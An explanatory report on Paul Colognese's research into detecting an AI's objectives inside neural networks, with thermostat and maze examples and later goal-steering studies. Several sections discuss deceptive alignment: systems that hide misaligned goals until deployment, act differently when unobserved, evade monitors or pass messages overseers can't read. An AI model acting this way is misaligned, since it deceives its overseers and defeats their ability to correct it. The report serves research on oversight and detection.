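# Paul Colognese on the difficulty of locating goals inside neural networks

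## What Colognese means by an AI's objective

A neural network takes in numbers that represent an input, such as an image or a piece of text. It multiplies and adds them through a series of layers to produce other numbers, which a program can turn into a word or a move in a game. The numbers the network stores and uses for every input are its weights. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the outputs score well on some measure, and they usually stay fixed after that. The intermediate results the network computes from a particular input are its activations, which differ from input to input. Engineers choose what training rewards, but nobody has to write down a goal for the network.

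Some networks trained in this way still behave as if they had goals. They solve new mazes or beat strong players at chess. If such a network pursues a goal, is there something in its weights or activations that a person could identify as that goal?

Paul Colognese, an alignment researcher, worked on this question in posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum between 2022 and 2024. He did the early work in MATS (ML Alignment Theory Scholars), a training programme for new researchers, where Evan Hubinger mentored him. He wrote one of the main posts with Arun Jose. Jose's *Trying to isolate objectives* describes his own earlier attempt to find the objective inside a network trained by reward, including the mistakes he made.

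Colognese asks about objectives because a network that scores well in training may have ended up with a different goal from the one its makers intended. Researchers call the task of preventing this mismatch inner alignment. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the word mesa-optimization for the case where the trained network is itself an optimizer. Colognese imagines an overseer, either a person or another system, that trains the AI, monitors it during training and afterwards, and can shut it down or retrain it. The overseer knows the network's architecture, has a record of its inputs and actions, and can inspect every weight and activation, but has trouble working out what those values mean.

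### Why watching the system is not enough

Colognese thinks that even very thorough observation of a system's behavior can fail to reveal its objective. Suppose that every training maze has a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner, and that one network's objective is to reach the cheese while another's is to reach the corner. Both networks take the same path through every training maze, so an overseer who watches them only in those mazes can't tell which network has which objective.

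Moving the cheese would distinguish the systems in this example. Colognese agrees that overseers should look for inputs that make such systems behave differently, but someone has to think of the right input first. That is easy in a maze with two candidate goals, but much harder when the overseer has no list of the goals a system might have learned.

Deceptive alignment is the worse case, in which a system has a goal its trainers would reject and understands its situation well enough to recognise that it is in training. It behaves well to get through training with its goal intact and reach deployment, where it can act differently. Such a system would deliberately act like one with a goal its trainers approve of, and it would do the same on new tests, however clever. Training doesn't help, because it selects systems by how they look to the overseer, and the deceptive system looks fine. Colognese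 concludes that in the worst case an overseer should treat everything it learns from outside behaviour as corrupted.

This argument implies that behavioural tests can't give certainty, but they can still be useful, since a system too weak to recognise a test can't game it. The argument also weakens the case for Colognese's own remedy, because a system that can fake its behaviour might be able to scramble its internals too. He raises this objection himself and answers that the overseer must catch the objective to deceive while it is forming, before the system can hide it. That seems right, but it is hard to do, because the overseer needs tools that run throughout training and work the first time.

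### From an intuition to a definition

To look inside a system for an objective, an overseer needs to know what would count as one. In his early writing, Colognese deliberately left "objective" undefined and relied on the intuition that some outcomes, such as a working factory or a profitable business, almost never come about by accident, and that a system that brings them about probably has to plan. Before it can plan for an outcome, the system must have something inside it that corresponds to that outcome. This is the objective, and it exists for a while before the outcome does. It may also change while the system is running, because a system in a complicated environment may have to take on new objectives.

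Colognese left the word "objective" vague, which let him ask whether an overseer would stay in control if it could detect every objective, judge it correctly and stop any system that had a disastrous one. He thought it would, under idealised assumptions. His argument depends heavily on one of them, that a system can't escape its overseer's control without having an objective that corresponds to doing so. But because the word was vague, nobody could test a claim to have found an objective. One reader complained that the argument was a castle in the air, and Colognese replied that it did feel rather empty as it stood.

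*High-level interpretability*, a post Colognese wrote with Jose and published on September 29, 2023, defines an AI's objective by its role in choosing actions. Whatever chooses an agent's actions is its action-selection mechanism, which may search through options and score them, follow learned rules of thumb, or do some of both. To choose well, the mechanism needs a criterion that separates actions leading to the target outcome (the state of the world that the agent steers towards) from actions that don't, and this criterion is the objective. In a chess engine that looks ahead through possible moves, the objective is the function that scores positions, and in a thermostat it is a stored temperature.

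The definition now identifies an objective by its function, so the overseer can look for it among the things the network uses when it chooses. An agent that runs entirely on rules of thumb can also have an objective, because the definition no longer requires planning.

But the new definition rests on two terms, "criterion" and "action-selection mechanism", that Colognese and Jose admit are fuzzy and may apply to different systems to different degrees. They are still fairly confident that some suitable version of each applies to the agents they worry about. The criterion also includes more than people would ordinarily call a goal. An agent that seeks cheese in a maze has to use the cheese's current location, so by this definition the location is part of its objective, even though it changes with every maze. What cheese looks like is also part of the objective, because the agent needs it to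 tell which object's location to use.

Colognese and Jose expect passing facts to be easier to detect than standing ones, though the standing ones are closer to what the overseer wants to know. They hope the overseer can use the passing facts to infer the standing ones. For example, an AI that is trying to remove its own off-switch would probably need to know where the switch is and how people guard it, so an overseer that found this information driving the AI's choices would have a warning. They concede, however, that the properties they can list are too weak to distinguish an objective from everything else the mechanism uses, such as ordinary facts from the agent's world model (its internal picture of its surroundings and of the effects its actions would have).

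*High-level interpretability* also holds that any notion of an objective should be *probable*, meaning that it will apply to the agents people build in future, and *predictive*, meaning that someone who knows an agent's objective can say which outcome the agent will pursue. Colognese and Jose think their argument supports the first property, and they say the second holds in theory, if one could fully understand the criterion. The two requirements conflict, because a looser reading of "criterion" makes it more certain that every agent has one but tells an overseer less about the agent. The research was meant to provide a full understanding of the criterion, so the notion has not yet been shown to be predictive in practice.

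In a later post, published after September 2023 and before the spring of 2024, Colognese turned to a less demanding concept, "Internal Target Information" (target information for short). This is whatever information about the target the action-selection mechanism uses to tell the right actions from the wrong ones. The overseer no longer has to find a complete standard of choice, because even a part or trace of it would help.

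The weaker notion is easier to defend, but finding an instance of it tells the overseer less. A bodyguard and an assassin may both carry the same politician's timetable. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers makes the general point that a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Colognese's definition addresses this by requiring that the agent *use* target information to pick actions that lead to the target. But an overseer may well find the information first and still have to work out how the agent uses it. The detection method sketched in the 2023 post already had this problem, since it couldn't distinguish an agent that goes to the cheese from one that avoids it. In *Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents*, Colognese treats "target information" and "internal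 objective" as synonyms, which makes the difference easy to miss.

### The argument that something must be there

What Colognese gets from the weaker notion is an argument that target information has to exist. It runs like this:

1. An agent, in his sense of the word, reliably selects actions that steer the world towards some set of target states.
2. To do this, its action-selection mechanism must tell actions that lead to the target from actions that don't.
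3. It can't tell them apart without some information about the target.
4. The mechanism uses the information to choose actions, and the actions produce the outcome. So the information is inside the agent before the outcome happens.
5. An overseer that can see inside the agent could therefore, in principle, read the information in time to intervene.

The first four steps are hard to reject outright, but each of them gives the overseer less than it seems to.

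Step 1 assumes that the system is an agent with a target, so it doesn't help in deciding whether a given network is one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) asks how to distinguish having a goal from having the possibility of achieving it, and questions the assumptions behind attempts to detect goals from both behaviour and internals. Colognese concentrates on agents that could bring about dangerous outcomes in the real world, which he assumes will have a world model and the ability to plan. This restriction is reasonable, but it means that some of the argument's plausibility comes from the assumption.

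The phrase "information about the target" in step 3 is also broad, because information can be good enough to sort actions without describing the outcome at all. For example, a newly hatched sea turtle crawls towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark natural beach is usually over the sea. It reliably reaches the water there, although the rule it follows isn't about water. An overseer that read the rule perfectly would find "go towards the light", and would need to know a fair amount about beaches to work out where the turtle was going. If there is a brightly lit hotel behind the dunes, the same rule leads the turtle inland. Colognese would presumably answer that a dangerous agent has to cope with unfamiliar situations, where a fixed cue like this fails, and that this is why he expects planning. That answer is partly convincing, but it makes the argument strongest for agents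 that plan and much weaker for the rest. Even for planners, he allows that the objective might take so alien a form that nobody could simply read the outcome from it.

Step 4 requires the information to come before the outcome but doesn't specify how long before. Information in the weights has been there since training, so the overseer has plenty of time to study it. Information that the agent works out as it goes may exist only briefly. Colognese gives an example in *Anomalous Concept Detection for Detecting Hidden Cognition*, in which someone instructs a chatbot to end each answer with an animal fact related to the question. The overseer would like to see signs of the animal early in the answer, but the chatbot may do all the relevant computation while producing the first word of the fact. The information still comes before the outcome, and a fast automatic monitor might catch it, but a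 human reader wouldn't have time to.

The largest gap is between steps 4 and 5. Information can exist in a network without forming a single object or being separable from its surroundings. Colognese himself says that the target information of an arbitrary agent will probably be extremely hard to detect and interpret, and he described his research as an effort either to find methods for doing so or to show that the task is too difficult. In *Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents*, he expects the information to be spread over many weights and activations, but still localised enough for the agent to use.

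If a network is an agent in Colognese's sense, the argument implies that it contains an objective, so an overseer that searches it and finds none should conclude that the search failed. But this holds for every search method, good or bad, and the argument gives no reason to expect that any of them will work.

By early 2024 Colognese had moved to a more modest question. *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks*, which the AI Alignment Forum's *Auditing Games* page dates to about February of that year, is about computation that leaves no evidence in a system's outward behaviour. The overseer only has to notice that such computation is happening. The follow-up on anomalous concepts suggests looking for concepts unrelated to the task, such as "bioweapons" in a system booking a holiday. An overseer could flag such a concept without locating a goal. Colognese adds that the method will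 probably fail on sufficiently capable deceptive models, which are the models whose behaviour overseers can't trust.

In May 2024, the newest post on Colognese's profile was an outreach piece, *Explaining the AI Alignment Problem to Tibetan Buddhist Monks*. It includes a looser version of the existence argument, in which future states embed themselves in the hearts of agents and so bring themselves about. He appears to have published nothing more on detecting objectives since.

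## Where a goal is stored in a thermostat and in a planning agent

Even if every agent must contain information about its target, an overseer still has to work out what that information looks like. In *Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents*, Colognese uses two thought experiments, a thermostat and a maze-solver. He already knows each agent's target and looks for it among the agent's parts. He warns that the post is low quality and that its lessons depend too much on these two designs, but says he published it because some people had found the examples helpful in conversation. They are useful mainly because anyone can check them by hand. Colognese gives formulas but almost no numbers, so this report supplies the numbers in the worked examples below.

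### The thermostat

The thermostat reads the room's temperature, T, and turns on either the radiator or the air conditioning. It should turn on the radiator when T is at or below the target temperature and the air conditioning when T is above it.

Colognese gets this behaviour from a network with one input, two hidden units and two outputs. A hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight, adds a fixed number called a bias, and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If the target is 20 degrees, the two hidden units compute:

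- h1 = ReLU(20 − T), which is how many degrees too cold the room is
- h2 = ReLU(T − 20), which is how many degrees too hot it is

The two outputs copy the hidden values, and the thermostat takes the action with the larger output, choosing the radiator if they tie. At 18 degrees the hidden values are 2 and 0, so the radiator comes on. At 23 degrees they are 0 and 3, so the air conditioning comes on.

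So where is the target? The unit h1 has a weight of −1 and a bias of 20, and h2 has a weight of 1 and a bias of −20. Colognese says that the biases store the target explicitly, and in this version they obviously do. (His diagram of the network leaves out the biases and the weights, as its caption admits, so the goal isn't in the picture.)

He then points out that many other networks implement the same thermostat. Pick any non-zero number α, multiply the weights and biases going into the hidden units by α, and multiply the weights coming out of them by 1/α. This is what happens in a room at 18 degrees:

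| α | Weight and bias of h1 | Hidden values | Outputs | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 and 20 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | Radiator |
| 3 | −3 and 60 | 6, 0 | 2, 0 | Radiator |
| −1 | 1 and −20 | 0, 2 | 0, −2 | Radiator |

With α = 3 the biases have size 60, and the number 20 no longer appears in the network. With α = −1 the two hidden units swap roles, so the unit that responded to cold now responds to heat, and the radiator comes on because 0 is larger than −2. An overseer who had learned from the original network that an active h1 means "too cold" would misinterpret this network, where it means "too hot".

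This kind of rescaling is well known in ReLU networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) used it to show that some measures of a trained solution's "flatness" can shrink a great deal without changing the network's behaviour. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists it among the weight changes that preserve a network's function, but allows only positive factors for ReLU. Colognese also allows negative factors, which works because his thermostat only compares its two outputs. A negative α changes the outputs, but the difference between them is still 20 − T, which determines the action.

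The target temperature can still be recovered after rescaling. Each hidden unit switches on or off at the temperature T where its weight times T plus its bias equals zero, which is minus the bias divided by the weight. In the version with α = 3, this is 60 divided by 3, or 20, and the other versions give the same answer. An overseer who searches the rescaled network for the number 20 will therefore miss it, but one who knows how the units use their weights and biases can calculate it with one division.

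### The goal as a mapping

Colognese concludes that it may be better to think of the target as encoded in the function from the thermostat's world model to its outputs. The world model is very crude, consisting of one number, the input. The rescaled networks contain different numbers but choose the same action at every temperature, so they share the mapping from temperature to action.

This seems right, but a complete mapping from situations to actions is very close to a complete description of behaviour, which the overseer couldn't get by watching the system from outside. This hardly matters for the thermostat, because anyone can try every temperature. For a more complicated agent, looking inside is only worthwhile if it yields something much shorter than the whole mapping, as the ratio of bias to weight does for the thermostat. Colognese partly allows for this, because he lets the mapping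 stop at intermediate values such as the hidden units.

The mapping also matters to anyone who wants to change the goal. Colognese observes that scaling both biases should change the temperature of the room. Scaling them up by 10 percent raises the target to 22 degrees in every version of the network. But in the version with α = 3, replacing the biases of 60 and −60 with 22 and −22 lowers the target to about 7 degrees.

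He adds that one can retarget the thermostat by changing only its input. If the thermometer reads two degrees low, the thermostat will heat the room to 22 degrees, although the ratio of bias to weight is still 20. One could say that its goal has changed, or that it has the same goal and a false belief about the room, since its behaviour is the same either way. An overseer who correctly read 20 from the weights would wrongly predict the room's temperature unless they had also checked what the input stood for.

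The internals of a larger network can change in many more ways without affecting its behaviour. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of such changes comes down to scaling, duplicating or adding hidden features. Added features could easily mislead an overseer. For example, an extra unit that computes ReLU(35 − T) and has outgoing weights of zero would have no effect on the thermostat, but an overseer could mistake 35 degrees for its target.

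To see how weakly a network's function can be related to its internals, Theiss and colleagues compared small networks by which inputs produced similar patterns of activation. Networks that computed exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity, and networks that computed different functions could have highly correlated ones. However, under certain conditions, choosing the equivalent network with the smallest weights removes the ambiguity, and training methods that penalise large weights roughly favour that choice.

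But even a unique network may not be readable. The rescaled thermostat with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases has an α of about 0.22 and biases of about 4.5, so the overseer still has to divide the biases by α to find the target temperature.

### The planning agent

Colognese's second agent sees a picture of a maze that contains a mouse, a yellow star and a red gem, and must produce a sequence of moves that takes the mouse to the star. It considers every plan up to some maximum length. For each plan, a world model simulates where everything would end up, and an evaluation function scores that end state. The agent then carries out the plan with the highest score. With four possible moves and plans of up to ten steps, it would have to simulate about 1.4 million plans, but the agent is hypothetical, so it doesn't need to be efficient.

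The evaluation function takes six numbers, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the mouse (mx, my), the star (ysx, ysy) and the gem (rgx, rgy). It ignores the gem's coordinates and computes:

V = −(|mx − ysx| + |my − ysy|)

The score is minus the number of squares from the mouse to the star, ignoring walls, so the best possible score is 0. Suppose the star is at (5, 7) and the gem is at (1, 3). A plan that leaves the mouse at (4, 7), next to the star, scores −1, and one that leaves it on the gem scores −8.

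Colognese skipped writing out a network for V because it seemed like too much effort, but a short one exists. The absolute value of x equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so V needs only four hidden units, two for each direction. Every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and every bias is 0. None of these numbers describes the star, which is the target because its coordinates get non-zero weights while the gem's get zeros.

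An overseer could at least recover a number in degrees from the thermostat. The planner's weights contain only a relation, that the mouse should be where the star is, and the planner gets the star's position from each new picture. Colognese says that no single weight or activation clearly represents the target, and that the evaluation function's weights and variables together contain it. The goal is implicit in how the parts connect, even though there are only a few parts and they are next to each other.

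A trained network may not store its goal this neatly. In *High-level interpretability*, Colognese and Jose remark that their exploratory work on real maze-solving networks suggested objectives that were sparse and non-local, meaning the relevant parts of the network were few but scattered across it. If so, an overseer would have to find these parts before working out what they do together.

The planner's goal is easy to change for someone who knows the wiring, which makes it a miniature of John Wentworth's proposal to find a model's search process and give it a new goal. Colognese wants to redirect the agent to the gem by swapping weights in the first layer of the evaluation function. He writes that one should swap the weights for the mouse and the gem, but this is a slip. It makes V measure the distance between the gem and the star, and neither of them moves, so every plan gets the same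 score. The swap that works is between the star and the gem:

| Where the plan leaves the mouse | Original score | Star and gem weights swapped | Mouse and gem weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 7), next to the star | −1 | −7 | −8 |
| (5, 7), on the star | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| (1, 3), on the gem | −8 | 0 | −8 |

Colognese had warned that the details of this part might be wrong, and his point still holds after the correction. After the right swap, the agent predicts the results of its plans as well as before but now chooses the plan that ends at the gem.

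### Reading the goal by maximizing the evaluation function

If V gives its highest score to the target, an overseer could feed it many different states and see which ones score highest. Colognese thinks this may be the best way to extract target information from this kind of agent, because the overseer doesn't have to interpret the weights one at a time.

This works in the toy model, though a single winning state isn't enough to identify the goal. On a ten-by-ten grid, there are a million ways to place the mouse, star and gem, and 10,000 of them get the maximum score of 0. In one of these, the mouse and star are both at (3, 3) and the gem is at (9, 1), which might suggest that the agent's goal is to have the mouse at (3, 3). The overseer would need to compare many winning states to see that the mouse and star always share a square and that the gem can be anywhere.

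The method also assumes that the overseer has already solved some hard problems, which Colognese lists as finding the part of the network that computes V, establishing that its output is an evaluation of world states, and being able to set its inputs. He expects the hardest part to be detecting the structure and realising that it is an evaluation function. That seems plausible, because out of context V is a circuit that measures how far apart two things are, and an agent could use such a circuit for many purposes. It counts as an evaluation here because the agent picks the plan with the highest output. If the agent picked the plan with the lowest output, the mouse would end up as far from the star as it could get. So the overseer also has to trace how the agent uses the output.

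The overseer must also know what the inputs mean, and even then the goal is ambiguous. V stays the same if the mouse and the star trade places, so the overseer cannot distinguish "the mouse reaches the star" from "the star reaches the mouse" by searching over V's inputs. This is harmless in Colognese's maze, where only the mouse moves. But if the two objects were a robot and a person, V would give the same score whether the robot walked over to the person or dragged the person over to itself. To know which to expect, the overseer would have to look at the world model and the actions available to the agent.

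Another limitation is that an overseer who looked only at the best states would miss differences in how an agent acts when it can't reach them. Colognese considered another evaluation function but put it aside because it was harder to write as a network. It scores a state as 10 minus a small penalty for each square on the shortest open path from the mouse to the star. This function and V have the same winning states, and they lead to the same result whenever the star is within reach. But if the star is too far away for any plan the agent can consider, V may send the mouse to a dead end separated from the star by one wall, while the path-based function would send it along the corridor that leads to the star. An agent in the real world may often be in this position, because it may rarely have a perfect state available.

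Colognese also considers training a probe to predict the outcome from the agent's internals. The overseer would then not have to find V first, but this method has its own problems.

### When something outside the function sets the target

Both toy agents have fixed goals, but Colognese briefly imagines more flexible versions, such as a thermostat with a second input that sets the target temperature. The hidden units would then compare the room's temperature with the target, and the weights would be the same whether the target was 15 degrees or 25. The target would be stored in an activation, so an overseer who studied only the weights would learn that the system regulates temperature but not what the target is.

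He also imagines a maze-solver whose evaluation function changes with a variable outside that function, so that the agent sometimes pursues the cheese and sometimes the gem. Colognese says this variable might count as target information too. It is then unclear whether the goal is the variable, the function, or both.

By Colognese's definition, the agent's goal is stored in both the variable and the function, because the agent uses both to distinguish good plans from bad ones. Suppose the variable is 0 for cheese and 1 for gem. An overseer who finds only the 1 can't tell what the agent is aiming for, because the label is arbitrary. Finding only the function would reveal the two possible targets but not which one is active. The thermostat's setting is a little easier to interpret, because 25 at least looks like a temperature.

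But something also has to set the variable, and Colognese doesn't pursue this. If the agent goes for the cheese while the overseer is watching and for the gem otherwise, the overseer most needs to know the rule that sets the variable. An overseer who read both the variable and the function correctly during an inspection would see only an agent going for the cheese. Colognese's definition doesn't settle how far back from the variable to look, because it doesn't specify where the action-selection mechanism begins. For safety, it seems sensible to include whatever decides between the targets, even though this makes what the overseer has to find larger and probably more spread out.

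A language-model agent can keep its goal outside the network, in ordinary text. In *Aligned AI via monitoring objectives in AutoGPT-like systems*, Colognese considers programs that call a language model repeatedly and pass its written output to later calls, to memory or to other tools. He assumes that no single call can pursue a goal successfully. The system has to act, see what happened and adjust, so information about the goal must pass from call to call, by default in language that an overseer can read. He thought deception would be difficult in such a system, because a deceptive call would have to write a prompt that made later calls share its goal without arousing the overseer's suspicion. He was more worried that if developers optimized the whole system for efficiency, the calls might come to exchange messages that people couldn't understand. GPT-4 already seemed able to compress and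 decompress prompts, and he doubted that such systems would stay competitive without this optimization. The written reasoning of leading models is still useful to overseers in 2026 but is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent.

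## Goals in networks with and without internal search

Colognese attributes goals both to a planner that generates and scores plans and to a thermostat that only applies a rule to a number. Other researchers think that a goal, or at least a dangerous one, requires a search process, so they would look for different things inside a network.

### Three accounts of what a goal requires

Hubinger and colleagues set the strictest condition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score highly on an objective function that it represents explicitly. Whether something is an optimizer depends on how it works inside, not on what it achieves. People optimized the bottle cap, and it keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't consider any alternatives.

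Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches over weights for a network that does well on the measure the trainers chose, the base objective. The network it finds may be only a good set of rules, in which case it is no more an optimizer than a bottle cap is. If the network also searches and scores, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses for scoring is its mesa-objective. A mismatch between the base objective and the mesa-objective is a failure of inner alignment. A goal inferred from behaviour isn't necessarily a mesa-objective, since an observer could infer a goal for a bottle cap too.

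John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, starts from the same picture and supposes that someone has excellent tools for reading networks. He proposes "retargeting the search", which means finding the AI's internal concept of something people would want it to aim at, such as what its user intends, then finding its search process and pointing the search at that concept. If this worked, it would remove the inner alignment problem, because nobody would have to hope that training had produced the right goal. People would still have to choose the goal well, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

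The proposal depends on two assumptions. The first is that the AI ends up with a usable concept of the desired target. Wentworth expects this if some version of the "natural abstraction hypothesis" is true, which is roughly the idea that different minds studying the same world tend to form the same concepts. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search process, one that accepts different goals as a satnav accepts any address. Wentworth says that either assumption could fail, but adds that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous.

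Colognese defines an objective as whatever the agent uses to select actions, including learned rules, so his definition doesn't require internal search. In April 2023 he described Wentworth's retargeting proposal as one way to carry out his own detection proposal in systems that have a search module with an "objective slot". An overseer who found the slot could monitor every goal that passed through it, so retargeting and detection would both depend on finding it. He and Jose also expect complex environments to push agents towards explicit optimization, which should give the agents' objectives more structure and make them easier to find.

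If they're wrong about that, there may be no slot that holds the goal. Suppose a mouse has learned to turn towards nearby yellow objects, to prefer rooms with tiled floors, where the yellow star usually is, and to leave dead ends. Together these rules take it to the star, although none of them describes reaching it. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the first rule would sometimes take the mouse to a red gem, but it would still head for the tiled rooms. An overseer who wanted to know the mouse's goal would have to work out what all the rules do together in the mazes it was likely to meet.

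Hubinger and colleagues give an overseer something fairly specific to look for, a part that generates options and a part that scores them. Colognese's definition is wider and includes thermostats, so an overseer can't assume that a system that meets it has either part. The wider definition is arguably justified only if dangerous systems might lack those parts, which Wentworth and his critics later debated.

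### Will trained networks search?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, commented on Wentworth's post that he doubted a model could be redirected just by rewriting its scoring rule. Search takes more computation than rules of thumb, and a model that can do 10^15 calculations can't compare 10^100 plans. If it compares only ten, or a million, most of the work lies in coming up with those plans. If that part of the model has learned to propose ways of getting cheese, a person who rewrites the scoring rule to favour gems will get whichever of the cheese plans is best for getting gems.

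Wentworth replied that a system can also use general methods to generate its shortcuts. His example was A*, a standard search algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which path to extend next. In a maze, the estimate can come from ignoring the walls and measuring the straight line to the destination. This works for any destination, so the shortcut is still useful when the goal changes.

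Shah asked why a system that only ever pursued one goal wouldn't learn many shortcuts specific to that goal during training. Wentworth had a different design in mind, in which the system calls its search process repeatedly on smaller problems. One would replace only the goal of the outermost call and leave the system free to set its own subgoals. Wentworth thought people already work somewhat like this, citing a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Shah accepted that a trained system could have this design, but he still expected real ones to rely more on skills tuned to their training and less on search.

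Another commenter brought up the chess engine Stockfish, which combines search with specialised knowledge about winning. If someone told it to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has, the search would still run, but its endgame tables would be useless. This is a good argument that a retargeted system would be less capable, but it doesn't show that the system would keep pursuing its old goal. How much the argument matters therefore depends on whether the retargeted system has to compete with unaltered ones.

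Goal-specific shortcuts are bad for Wentworth's proposal but may help Colognese's. An endgame table that sorts positions into wins, draws and losses is strong evidence about the engine's goal. A network full of such shortcuts would be hard to redirect, but the overseer might still be able to read its goal if they could recognise what the shortcuts were for.

### Early attempts to isolate a goal

In *Trying to isolate objectives*, Arun Jose tried to find a network's goal by giving it a new one and seeing which weights changed. He trained the network on one reward for a long time, so that it would already understand its environment well, and then on a different reward. He hoped that the difference between the two sets of weights would mostly reflect the change of objective. That would be reasonable if the network worked out each action from its knowledge and its goal. But if the weights also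 store habits of action, the second round of training changes those too, along with any part of the world model that the new task requires.

Jose then subtracted the weight difference from the original network, expecting the resulting network to avoid whatever the second reward had encouraged. Since the subtraction would also damage the network's abilities, he briefly retrained it on the first reward to restore them. The retrained network showed no visible tendency to avoid the second reward. Jose concluded that he had been wrong to assume reversing a change in the weights would reverse the change in the goal. He suggested training copies of the network on several unrelated rewards and averaging the weight changes, so that irrelevant changes might cancel out.

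One reader replied that agents probably don't internalize a single objective. Another thought small networks would mostly learn simple rules, because an explicit objective is useful only to a system that already has some kind of search. Jose's result fits both views, but it would also fit a network with a single objective that his method was too crude to isolate. He had already listed enough problems with the method that its failure is weak evidence about the network.

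A project from August 2024 studied the question by changing an agent's goal often. The researcher trained a small agent on a four-by-four grid containing three coloured keys and a moving obstacle. The purple key gave the highest reward for 15 rounds of training, then the blue key did for the next 15, and so on. At first the agent needed more than 15 rounds to become good at either task. Later it could switch within 15 rounds, and it usually ended with an average reward between 0.9 and 0.95, out of a maximum close to 1. The pattern held across ten random starting points, although performance sometimes dropped temporarily.

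The researcher guessed that the network had a separate part for its goal, but hadn't yet looked for it. Fast switching suggests that the network kept something useful from one phase to the next, but that could just be the ability to recognise keys and avoid the obstacle, which both tasks need. The researcher planned a more demanding test, which was to edit the network so that it collected a key of a colour it had never learned to seek.

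In 2023, Alex Turner, Ulisse Mini and colleagues steered a network by editing something that looked like a goal. They studied a network trained to guide a mouse to cheese in mazes and identified eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location. A channel is a grid of activations laid out like the picture the network sees, so a high value in one place can mark an object there. Changing these channels gave them only partial control over where the mouse went, because the network had several targets, depending on the maze, and held information about the cheese in more than one place.

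Researchers could redirect the mouse through its cheese channels without first finding a search process. This is possible because a system can have a slot for its target without doing any search, as a thermostat with a temperature dial does. But the cheese channels take only a location, not an arbitrary goal. A mouse that goes to an empty square marked by its cheese channels may still be seeking cheese and falsely believe the cheese is there, like a thermostat that misreads the temperature because its thermometer is faulty.

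### An agent with goal-specific reflexes

In a more ambitious test in June 2025, a researcher in the MATS programme set out to retarget an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns rewards for a long list of achievements. Many of these have others as prerequisites, so the researcher hoped the agent had learned to reason towards subgoals. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 5 million weights, and was trained for a billion steps.

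The researcher first trained probes to predict, from the agent's activations, what it would gather, craft, achieve or interact with next. These probes were quite accurate, but probes trained only on the game state the agent received as input were about as accurate, presumably because the sensible next step was often obvious from that state. When the researcher altered the activations using the directions the probes had found, the agent didn't pursue different goals.

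Changing the weights worked much better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows or one for making torches, while discouraging large changes to the weights. They then moved only the most-changed weights from a copy into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new reward. When the researcher moved the weights for two rewards together, the agent mostly pursued both.

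Repeating the training with the same reward but different random game worlds tended to change many of the same weights. The weights for hunting zombies also overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons, as one would expect of similar tasks. So these weights had something to do with the tasks.

The researcher didn't think this amounted to finding a goal that the agent reasoned towards. The agent seemed to have reflexes tied to particular goals, which one could strengthen or weaken, but no single place where one could write in any goal. The method also requires a copy of the agent already trained towards the new goal, so it can transfer a known goal but can't help an overseer find out what an agent wants. The researcher suggested that agents built on language models might be easier to redirect, because they may have learned about almost any goal someone would want to give them.

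### Planning inside Sokoban networks

Work on the puzzle game Sokoban shows that networks trained on reward alone sometimes learn more than reflexes. The player pushes boxes around a grid until each is on a target square. The player can't pull them, so one careless push may make a level impossible, and good play requires thinking ahead.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban on an eight-by-eight grid. The network is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game works and no planning algorithm. It is also recurrent, so it carries some activations over from one step to the next. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence what it does.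 An agent can meet this definition without a separate part that simulates the world.

They trained probes to predict whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Another set predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The simplest probes received only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, yet they did far better than probes that received the board. Probes on the Craftax agent had shown no such advantage. The Sokoban result suggests that the network had already computed where the boxes would go, since a probe that small couldn't have computed it from the board.

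The predicted pushes usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw the network build these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in one level it dropped an attractive but blocked route and found a longer one. They could also steer the agent by altering the plan in its activations. This is better evidence than the probes alone, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does.

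In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a network with the same basic design and found that they could read its plans without probes. They classed 59 of its 96 channels as path channels, which together hold the plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. To test the classification, they stopped channels from carrying over information from earlier steps. Doing this to the path channels cut the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. When they matched the group sizes by choosing 37 path channels at random, the drop was still 41.3%.

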